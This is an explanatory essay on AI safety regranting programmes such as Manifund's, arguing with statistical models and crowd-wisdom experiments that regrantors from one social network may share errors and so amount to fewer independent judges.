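# Correlated judgment among AI safety regrantors drawn from one social network

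## Regranting in AI safety and the people who do it

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several individuals, called regrantors, and lets each of them decide what to fund. Regrantors usually have other jobs. The method has a short history in AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud, ran the first large programme in 2022. Manifund, a small nonprofit with a public website for funding proposals, has run one every year since 2023.

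Supporters of regranting hope, among other things, that many people with their own budgets will fund more varied projects than one foundation would and will not all make the same mistake. But most AI safety regrantors come from two overlapping communities. They read the same websites and go through the same training programmes, and some work for the same companies. So when one of them is wrong about a project, the others may be wrong about it too.

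### One grant, from donor to project

In 2023 an anonymous donor supplied most of the money for Manifund's first round. Manifund, a nonprofit, explained at the launch that it credits donors' money to the budgets of regrantors, who pick projects and publish their reasons. One of that year's regrantors was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

That summer Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on the site to spend six months testing whether "developmental interpretability" was a workable line of research. They hypothesized that neural networks acquire much of their internal structure in abrupt shifts during training, and that researchers who watch the structure form might understand it better. The proposal listed no other secured funding, only requests pending with two other funds.

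Hubinger already knew Hoogland, having mentored him in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. He did not need a committee's approval. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reports that Hubinger became the main funder of a $143,200 grant and that three other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, contributed the rest. Manifund's role is mostly clerical. It checks that a grant is legal and fits its charitable mission, and it can veto a grant but says it defers strongly to the regrantor.

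Hoogland's group became a research organisation, Timaeus. Within months it had a much larger grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Richardson puts at $500,000 and Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) at $455,000. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. Hoogland told Richardson that the first grant let the team start months earlier, and that making the grant public helped with later funders. Richardson thinks the later money would probably have come anyway.

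At Coefficient Giving (until 2025, Open Philanthropy), the same proposal would have gone to salaried specialists. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, who find most of their grants through their own research rather than through applications. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, relied on applications. Its managers scored each proposal and the fund paid for those whose average score cleared a threshold, according to someone who had served there and described the process in the comments on Manifund's launch. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, says it normally responds in six to eight weeks. A regrantor can decide alone to fund a proposal, and can offer money to someone who has not applied.

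### The organisers' case

The simplest argument for regranting is speed. Manifund (2025) reports that it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. If AI is advancing quickly, a safety project may be worth much more if it starts a few months sooner.

Regranting also lets donors use local knowledge they don't have themselves. Richardson argues that a donor can learn from public sources that Hubinger is a capable researcher, but not what Hubinger knows about a former student. This knowledge can be very specific, as a smaller grant from the same year shows. Joel Becker, another regrantor, came across Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was hesitating over whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.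 Long later founded Eleos AI, which has since assessed the welfare of a Claude model at Anthropic's request.

The organisers also expect many regrantors together to have wider contacts than any one staff. The FTX Future Fund started from this idea in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). Because it thought large funders miss good opportunities, it looked for people with grant ideas it would not have had itself, and it warned that its list would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism. Manifund (2026) adds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because each person starts with the best opportunity they know of, while the professional has already funded the best ones.

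Finally, the organisers want decisions to be less centralised. Someone who decides alone and answers for the result can back a speculative project that a committee would end up rejecting. Manifund compares this to angel investing, in which individuals put their own money into very young companies. It also thinks adding regrantors is easier than enlarging a foundation, which must hire, train and manage staff.

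Only some of these arguments need the regrantors to differ from one another. Regrantors can make grants quickly even if they all think alike, and Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland was useful whatever the other regrantors knew. But the claims about contacts and decentralisation do need them to differ. If twenty regrantors have the same five acquaintances in mind, they will all try to fund the same five projects with their first $100,000, and the twentieth budget will go to projects about as far down the list as the professional's last one.

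### Two communities and their meeting places

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that urges people to give where they estimate each dollar will do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also describes it as a social and ideological movement, and says AI safety probably wouldn't exist in its present form without it. Many people in the movement also belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason well where the dangers of advanced AI have been a central topic from the beginning.

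Much of the field publishes its ideas on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where funders also announce their programmes. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an events venue in Berkeley called Lighthaven, and a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. MATS brings researchers together as mentors and students, and Constellation, also in Berkeley, provides a shared office for people from different AI safety organisations. The first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 included staff of Constellation, Google DeepMind, the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the funder Longview Philanthropy.

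People also move between roles in this circle. Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors had earlier received its grants, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. Becker began as a regrantor and later joined METR. Regrantors share a chat server and can attend dinners and meetups, which Manifund advertises as a benefit of joining.

None of this proves that they think alike. Members of both communities often argue with each other at length, and some people with close ties to effective altruism, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, keep their distance from the label. Shared forums and offices give people the chance to pick up the same ideas, but other evidence is needed to show how far they do.

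### The funding landscape in late 2026

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, gives rough estimates of how much each of thirteen AI safety funders will donate this year. The table shows seven of them. Some money appears in more than one row, and the figure for Coefficient Giving comes from its budget for all kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Who chooses the grants |
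|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Salaried staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A small staff team, with no application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Staff who advise large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Twelve part-time recommenders, plus about 40 "Speculators" with their own budgets |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Fifteen part-time evaluators, plus "direct grantors" with their own budgets |
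| Manifund | $8 million | Regrantors, and donors who use the site |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | One full-time head and part-time advisers, from applications |

Regranting in Manifund's form therefore makes up less than half a percent of the total, but relying on part-time individuals is much more widespread. SFF's Speculators are effectively regrantors, with roughly $20 million in total for quick grants. In the main rounds at SFF and Lightcone Commons, several assessors each state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and software uses their answers to calculate an allocation.

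The money comes from fewer people than the number of funds suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main source of Coefficient Giving's budget. Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, put in $34 million. Both men contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has conceded that much of the field's funding is concentrated in it, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

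New donors are on the way. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also has 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That figure covers all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

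Manifund is already courting these donors. It says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgment but no money to spare until now, so this year it is asking them to fund part of their own budgets. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, senses a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022.

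Adding donors may not make judgment more varied. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Transformer's article warns of group-think because the donors would share a worldview with the organisations they fund, including some whose job is to monitor Anthropic. The donors' budgets may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI as well, in which case an AI crash would hit old and new donors at once.

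### Noticing, judging and valuing

Grantmakers can differ in what they notice, how they judge it, and what they value. A common background can reduce any one of these differences without affecting the others.

The grants a regrantor notices depend on dealflow, the stream of possible grants that reaches them through applications and contacts. Hubinger noticed Hoogland partly because of MATS. Regrantors might never have noticed an equally good group that had no link to MATS and whose members didn't read LessWrong, although Manifund lets anyone post a proposal.

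Four regrantors can read the same proposal and all overrate it for the same reason, for instance because they all learned from the same essays that studying the insides of neural networks is a promising route to safety. Manifund looks for regrantors who cover different cities, subjects and kinds of employer. This should help them find a wider range of people, but it does not correct shared errors in judgment. A regrantor in London who learned the field from the same reading as one in Berkeley may find different people and then assess them in the same way.

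Valuing means deciding which outcomes are worth paying for, such as a slightly lower chance of human extinction or more certain help for people AI is harming today. Regrantors' values are similar partly by design. Manifund said in 2023 that it had picked regrantors who shared its values and prioritized global catastrophic risks, and a donor who delegates a budget presumably wants this. Someone with other priorities may think the resulting grants are misguided, but they would be disagreeing about aims, and would still disagree if every regrantor's predictions came true.

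Agreement is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose five colleagues all tell a visitor that the last bus leaves at 11:40. If each of them rides that bus home, the visitor can rely on the answer. But if all five got the time from the same old office timetable, and the bus company has since changed the schedule, they are all wrong, and asking a sixth colleague will not help. This can happen even if they have never discussed buses with each other. The visitor hears the same answer in both cases, and on any night when the old timetable happens to be right, seeing the bus leave at 11:40 will not help the visitor tell the two groups apart.

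Mistakes that tend to occur together in this way are called correlated errors. They reduce the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent people who would be as informative as the actual group. It is unclear how much of the agreement among AI safety regrantors comes from what each of them knows and how much comes from a shared timetable.

The Timaeus grant shows why this is hard to settle. Richardson treats backing from several expert regrantors as further evidence that a proposal is good, and gives Timaeus as the example. But Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* reports that Weinberg and Kidd contributed because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. They may have weighed his reasons and found them convincing, or they may have deferred to him, adopting his view because he held it. Support from four regrantors can therefore reflect anywhere from one to four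 independent assessments. The later grants do not settle the question either, because those funders could see who had already given.

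## How shared errors reduce the value of many judges

The more correlated the errors of Timaeus's four backers are, the fewer independent assessments their judgments amount to. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 0 when one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when the two always make the same error.

### Averaging estimates

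Suppose n judges each estimate how much good a project would do, and a fund uses the average of their estimates. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. Assume that no judge is consistently too generous or too harsh, and that every judge's errors have the same variance σ², the average squared error.

To find the variance of the average, add up the n individual variances and the covariances between judges. Each judge has n − 1 colleagues, which makes n(n − 1) covariances, and each of these is ρσ² on average. Averaging then divides the total by n²:

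variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/n comes from errors specific to each judge, and it shrinks towards zero as more judges join. The term ρσ² comes from errors they share and does not depend on n, so the variance stays above ρσ² however many judges the fund consults.

With m fully independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

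effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and commented that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". For a group of 13 they look like this:

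| Error correlation ρ | Effective number among 13 judges | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.3, enlarging the group from 13 judges to 100 would raise the effective number only from 2.8 to 3.3. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little". Clemen's (1989) review, *Combining forecasts*, reports that Robin Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, using more when the forecasters differed more. It also reports that Libby and Blashfield found that the first two or three forecasts brought most of the gain in accuracy.

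*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, derives the same ceiling of 1/ρ but warns that it applies when every pair of judges is equally correlated. That probably isn't true of regrantors, because people belong to social circles and their errors are likely to be more correlated within a circle than between circles. For example, twelve judges in three circles of four, with an error correlation of 0.6 inside each circle and none between circles, have an effective number of 4.3. If a fund recruits more people from the same three circles, that number can never exceed 5, but adding four people from a fourth circle would raise it to 5.7.

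### Voting, and copying a leader

Many funding decisions are yes-or-no choices, and the classic result about such choices is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 13 people is right 77% of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

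Secret ballots alone don't make voters independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people who never influence each other still respond to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. Evidence that misleads one of them tends to mislead the others.

Even a weak correlation between voters can undo the conclusion of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority vote among 13 voters is right 72% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 75%, because a very large group is right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it isn't. The correlation between two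 voters in this example is only 0.125.

Deference has a similar effect, and Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* how to convert it into a correlation. In the simplest case, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone, and the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. The correlation ρ between two voters is then π², because their votes are linked only when both copy the leader. If 13 people each copy the leader a third of the time, ρ is about 0.11 and they are worth 5.6 independent judges. If they copy half the time, ρ is 0.25 and they are worth 3.3.

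That seems to allow for occasional deference, but the guarantee of near-certainty fails at a much lower ρ. If voters on their own are 30 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one, Karge can guarantee that a growing group of them will converge on the right answer only while ρ is below about 0.05. People's judgments can also become correlated without a leader, for instance when they see one another's estimates before settling on their own.

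### When one approval is enough

The formula for averages suited the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers averaged their scores. It is not enough to assess regrantors, who neither average nor vote. Under their single-approval rule, a project gets money if any one of them wants to fund it. A good project therefore goes unfunded only if every regrantor misses it, so the relevant measure is how often they all miss the same good project.

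Suppose 13 regrantors each have a 20% chance of spotting a good project, which means both hearing of it and recognising that it is good. If the regrantors are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^13, or 5.5%, so at least one of them funds it 94.5% of the time. If they are identical, they amount to one person and fund it 20% of the time.

Cases in between require a model of how the regrantors' misses are correlated. In the beta-binomial model, each good project's appeal to the whole circle is drawn from a beta distribution. If a project's appeal is 0.6, each regrantor independently has a 0.6 chance of picking it. The average appeal is 0.2, and ρ determines how widely appeal varies between projects. At ρ = 0.3, about a third of good projects have an appeal below 0.05.

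The first regrantor misses the project with probability 0.80. If the first has missed it, the project probably has low appeal, so the second misses it with probability 0.86, and the third, after two misses, with probability 0.89. After twelve misses, the thirteenth misses it with probability 0.97. Multiplying all 13 probabilities gives a 36% chance that everyone misses the project, so somebody funds it only 64% of the time.

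A fund would need between four and five independent regrantors to do as well as this. The formula for averages gave 2.8 at the same correlation, so the effective number of judges depends on the judges' task. The result also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose the regrantors all follow the same blog post on 30% of projects and judge independently on the other 70%. This also makes ρ equal to 0.3, but at least one regrantor now funds the good project 72% of the time.

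Correlation makes the most difference to rare events in which every judge is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. A correlation of 0.2 between the scores behind their answers, which is a different measure from ρ, raised this to about one in 2,000.

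### Harmful projects

Some projects do damage, for instance by publishing a technique that makes AI systems more dangerous. Under the single-approval rule, one mistaken regrantor is enough to fund such a project.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a harmful action becomes more likely when more people are each able to take it alone. In one of their examples, many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and one did, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin who thought a few of them could do little harm. If each of N well-meaning people has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Nobody has to be selfish or biased. In one of their calculations,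 each person's estimate has a typical error as large as the harm itself, and four people are enough to make the chance about 50%.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. In a large group of independent judges, the average estimate tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. When any judge can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

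Their formula assumes independent errors, and correlation weakens the curse. Suppose each of the 13 regrantors would wrongly approve a certain harmful project with probability 0.05. The same beta-binomial model then gives these results:

| Error correlation ρ | Somebody funds the good project | Somebody funds the harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 22% |
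| 0.5 | 49% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Correlation therefore makes both good and harmful projects less likely to be funded. Whether this helps overall depends on how bad the harmful projects are. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, and a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, independent regrantors do slightly better than regrantors with ρ = 0.3. If a harmful project does twice as much damage, the independent group does a little more harm than good overall, while the correlated group still does more good than harm. Independence is clearly better when bad grants merely waste money.

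But a fund worried about harm has better ways to prevent it than choosing like-minded regrantors. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, hold a vote, or act alone only when their own estimate is well above zero. They even consider letting the tallest person decide, which would have the same effect as the bottom row of the table, where one person's judgment settles everything.

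A milder rule would require two approvals, which would delay grants. With 13 independent regrantors, at least two would approve the good project 77% of the time and the harmful one 14% of the time. Both figures are better than those for correlated regrantors at ρ = 0.3 under the single-approval rule. If the correlated regrantors also needed two approvals, they would fund the good project only 48% of the time and the harmful one about as often as the independent group.

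Some argue that the unilateralist's curse does less damage than it seems to. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats this concession as the main lesson. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to acting alone that the curse happened to help. Supporters of regranting can claim that AI safety funding is in the same position if committees reject too many speculative projects, but the mathematics of correlation can't show whether they do.

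### What several approvals are worth

Correlated regrantors fund fewer harmful projects, but each one that gets through has more willing backers on average. This is because correlation doesn't change the average number of approvals per harmful project, so the same number of approvals is concentrated on fewer projects. A harmful project that gets through has an average of 1.3 willing backers when regrantors are independent and 3 when ρ = 0.3. If regrantors were identical, all of them would want to fund it.

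Shared errors matter to anyone who treats several backers as a sign of quality, as Richardson does with Timaeus. Suppose a donor shows a proposal to four regrantors and all four approve. Each regrantor approves the good project with probability 0.2 and the harmful one with probability 0.05, so one approval multiplies the odds that the proposal is the good project by four. If the regrantors are independent, four approvals multiply the odds by 256. If their approvals are correlated at ρ = 0.3, all four multiply the odds by less than 7, so the last three combined contribute a factor of only 1.7.

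### Whom to add to a group

If a fund's judges share errors, it might do better to recruit someone who makes different mistakes, even if that person makes more of them. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) worked out when this is true for groups that average their estimates. A less skilled judge can improve the average more than another expert would, just as a mediocre asset can improve a portfolio if its price moves differently from the rest.

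The variance formula shows why. Suppose a group of n judges has an average with error variance v. A new judge has error variance s², and the covariance between the newcomer's errors and the group's average error is c. The new average then has variance

[n²v + 2nc + s²] / (n + 1)²

Only 2nc + s² depends on who the newcomer is, where s² is the newcomer's own inaccuracy and c is their overlap with the group. Because c is multiplied by 2n, overlap matters far more than skill in a large group. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, which also allows for biased forecasters, reaches a similar result for large groups, with a linear tradeoff between diversity and accuracy.

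Twelve judges whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another are worth 2.79 independent judges. Adding a thirteenth judge of the same kind would bring this to 2.83, while adding an outsider whose errors are typically twice as large but unrelated to the group's would bring it to 3.04. The outsider's errors could be nearly three times as large as a group member's before the thirteenth judge became the better choice. If the group had only one judge, the outsider's errors could be only about a quarter larger before a second judge of the same kind became the better choice.

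This advice applies less neatly to regrantors, because the single-approval rule doesn't dilute an outsider's mistakes the way averaging does. In the earlier example with good and harmful projects and ρ = 0.3, adding a thirteenth regrantor from the same circle as the first 12 raises the chance that somebody funds the good project by 1.2 percentage points, and the chance for the harmful project by 0.6. An equally skilled, independent outsider raises them by 7.4 and 3.9 points. Compared with the insider, the outsider finds about six times as many of the good projects that the first 12 missed.

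Suppose a less skilled outsider spots the good project with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, but still wrongly approves the harmful one with probability 0.05. The gains become 3.7 points for the good project and 3.9 for the harmful one. A committee that averages might still want this person. A donor handing out budgets should look for outsiders who can reliably tell good projects from harmful ones, or ask for a second approval on grants that could do harm.

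### Measuring ρ

All these results depend on ρ, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are illustrative values. Only data on regrantors' actual errors could show which of them, if any, is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which it converts to 2.18 effective judges, but that result is not evidence about people.

For human experts, researchers have more often measured how closely judges' estimates agree. Broomell and Budescu collect several examples in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 for doctors and 0.82 to 0.97 for economic and sports forecasts.

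It would be a mistake to put these numbers straight into the formula for the effective number of judges. They are correlations between estimates, and two good forecasters will agree partly because both are tracking the truth. An equation in the same paper separates the two sources of agreement. If two judges' estimates have a correlation r with each other, and each has a correlation v with the truth, then the correlation that remains once the truth is taken out is

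(r − v²) / (1 − v²)

If errors are unrelated to the true values, this is the error correlation ρ. Suppose each *Time* forecaster's estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with actual sales. The error correlation would then be 0.22, and the 13 forecasters would be worth 3.6 independent ones. If the correlation with actual sales were only 0.5, but the forecasters agreed with each other just as much, the error correlation would be 0.47 and the group would be worth 2 independent forecasters.

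Broomell and Budescu also studied why judges agree. In their model, each judge weights pieces of information and adds them up. They found that overlap in the information usually affects agreement more than whether judges weight it alike. They asked 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts to value players from a few statistics, without seeing the players' names. Agreement was highest (0.88) in the group whose statistics overlapped the most and lowest (0.61) in the group whose statistics overlapped the least, although the two groups in between were in the opposite order from what the overlap would predict. If the same holds for grantmaking, giving regrantors different sources of information may help more than picking people with different tastes who all read the same things.

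Researchers can calculate v for judgments about baseball seasons or magazine page counts because the outcomes become known. For research grants, someone would have to establish years later how good each project was, including projects that nobody funded, since failing to fund a good project is also an error.

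## Experiments in which people saw each other's estimates

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by asking questions whose answers they already know. They collect private estimates, show people what others have said, invite revisions, and check whether the group moved towards the truth or only towards agreement. Two such experiments, from 2011 and 2017, seem to support opposite conclusions.

### Guessing Swiss crime figures

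For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Students gave five estimates in a row for each quantity. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones.

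On two of the six questions, students saw nobody else's answers between rounds. On another two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on the remaining two they saw all 12 students' estimates from every earlier round. Each question appeared under all three conditions in different groups, so the experimenters could compare answers to the same question with and without influence.

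The true number of murders was 198, but a few students' first guesses were so high that the average was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, 174, which gives very large guesses less weight.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply. The group's error fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates above and below the true value and took the smaller number, so a group scored 6 if the truth lay in the middle and 0 if everyone had erred in the same direction. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one and made students more confident. A donor who consulted such a group after the fifth round would hear 12 confident, similar answers that were, together, hardly more accurate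 than its 12 first-round answers.

Individual students did benefit, though. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average, 110, has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If both then move to 110, the average stays the same, but each person is closer to the truth. In Zurich the variance fell and the group's error did not rise, so the average squared error of the individuals must have fallen. This exchange helps someone who wants one good adviser, but it removes most of the independence that someone seeking 12 separate opinions wants.

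### Groups with and without a centre

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger online experiment, with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered each question three times, and more accurate answers earned more money.

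Thirteen groups were decentralised networks, in which each person had four neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' estimates between rounds. In another thirteen, which were centralised, one randomly chosen person saw the average of the other 39 people's estimates, and each of the 39 saw only that person's estimate. In eight control groups, people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

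The table gives the error of the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's first answers to the same question.

| Type of group | Error in round one | Error in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person's first estimate pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person's first estimate pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

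In the decentralised groups the spread fell by 43%, as it had in Zurich, but this time the group's average improved by about a tenth, with improvement in 12 of the 13 groups. The average individual error fell by more, from 0.99 to 0.76.

In the centralised groups, the result depended on the person in the middle, who pulled the group towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27. Over all 57 questions, the average error fell by about 0.05, close to the fall of 0.08 in the decentralised groups. But the results varied much more between questions, from an improvement of 0.80 to a worsening of 0.57, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 in the decentralised groups.

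### Why the average can improve

It isn't obvious why a decentralised group's average should move at all. Becker and colleagues start from a model in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old one and their neighbours':

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the same α, their estimates move closer together but the average stays the same. For example, three people guess 100, 130 and 160 when the truth is 100, and each sees the average of the other two. With α = 0.5, their estimates become 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the average is still 130.

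If the most accurate person has an α of 0.9, the middle one 0.7 and the least accurate 0.5, their new estimates are 104.5, 130 and 137.5. The average falls to 124 because the most accurate person's estimate changes only slightly, while the others' estimates, taken together, move closer to it.

Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors made larger revisions, even after controlling for the tendency of inaccurate people's estimates to be further from their neighbours' estimates. The partial correlation was modest, at 0.25, but groups where it was stronger improved more. The experimenters suggest that accurate people may have had some sense that they were right, or may have focused more on the picture and less on others.

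This mechanism fails when people are sure of a wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. On such tricky questions, the people who don't revise their estimates are the ones who are wrong, and the group moves toward them. The gain in group accuracy may also not hold in other settings. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, individuals again became more accurate, but groups converged on the average of their first estimates without improving it.

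### Reconciling the two results

Both kinds of group in Zurich that exchanged answers were decentralised, since every student had the same information about the others. Becker and colleagues therefore expected them to improve, and they attribute the missing effect to the size of the groups. They simulated the Zurich design and estimated that, with groups of 12, it would fail to detect a real improvement more than half the time. This means both results could be true, but the simulation doesn't show that the Zurich groups improved.

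Across the experiments, the spread of estimates shrank proportionally more than the error of their average, which is the effect that matters most to an outside observer. In Becker's decentralised groups, the average was typically off by about 0.7 times the spread before people saw each other's answers, and by about 1.1 times the spread afterwards. The closer agreement made the groups look much more accurate than they were, although their accuracy had improved slightly.

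Researchers have since tried to work out when influence helps. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses the identity above to explain that a group gains if its members' errors shrink by more than its diversity does. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the effect depends on how the first guesses are distributed. The Zurich data suggest why. Extreme guesses inflated the ordinary average so much that it beat individual first estimates only 21% of the time, so a group that followed a randomly chosen student would usually have done better than one that took the average.

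Recent work also suggests that people copy less steadily than the weighted-average model implies. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared standard models of social influence with ones in which a person attends to a single source at a time or sometimes ignores what they see. The models with selective attention predicted better on 14 of 15 datasets, some from earlier experiments and some newly assembled. The paper studies how people revise their judgments and doesn't test whether groups become more accurate, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who reads a prominent thinker has adopted that thinker's view.

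A community that follows a few prominent thinkers resembles Becker's centralised groups more than the decentralised ones. The resemblance is partial, because members also talk to one another and the thinkers may disagree. In Becker and colleagues' simulations, the benefits of a decentralised network survived a little centralisation, but as centralisation increased, the result depended increasingly on the most prominent person. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, likewise warn that a group's accuracy can drop significantly when a few influential members drive its decision.

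Becker and colleagues chose their central people at random, whereas prominent thinkers have usually earned their attention. If they earned it by being right, following them could be better than following a random participant. But a good record on one question may not carry over to the next. In Becker's data, the correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of question was only 0.03 to 0.04. Expertise in AI safety probably carries over better than skill at estimating numbers of candies, but someone who saw a danger early isn't necessarily good at choosing projects to reduce it.

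### How wise crowds are to begin with

These experiments measure how a crowd's accuracy changes when its members influence each other. They don't show that an independent crowd is very accurate. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined 8,650 sets of economic forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast beat every individual in 1.7% of cases and beat most individuals in 66.8%. In the other third, at least half the forecasters did as well as the average or better.

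Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose estimates were just as widely spread but centred on the truth. The simulated crowd beat most of its members 99.8% of the time. The crowd of real economists did much worse because, on most questions, their errors tended to be in the same direction and so didn't cancel out. This can happen without any copying.

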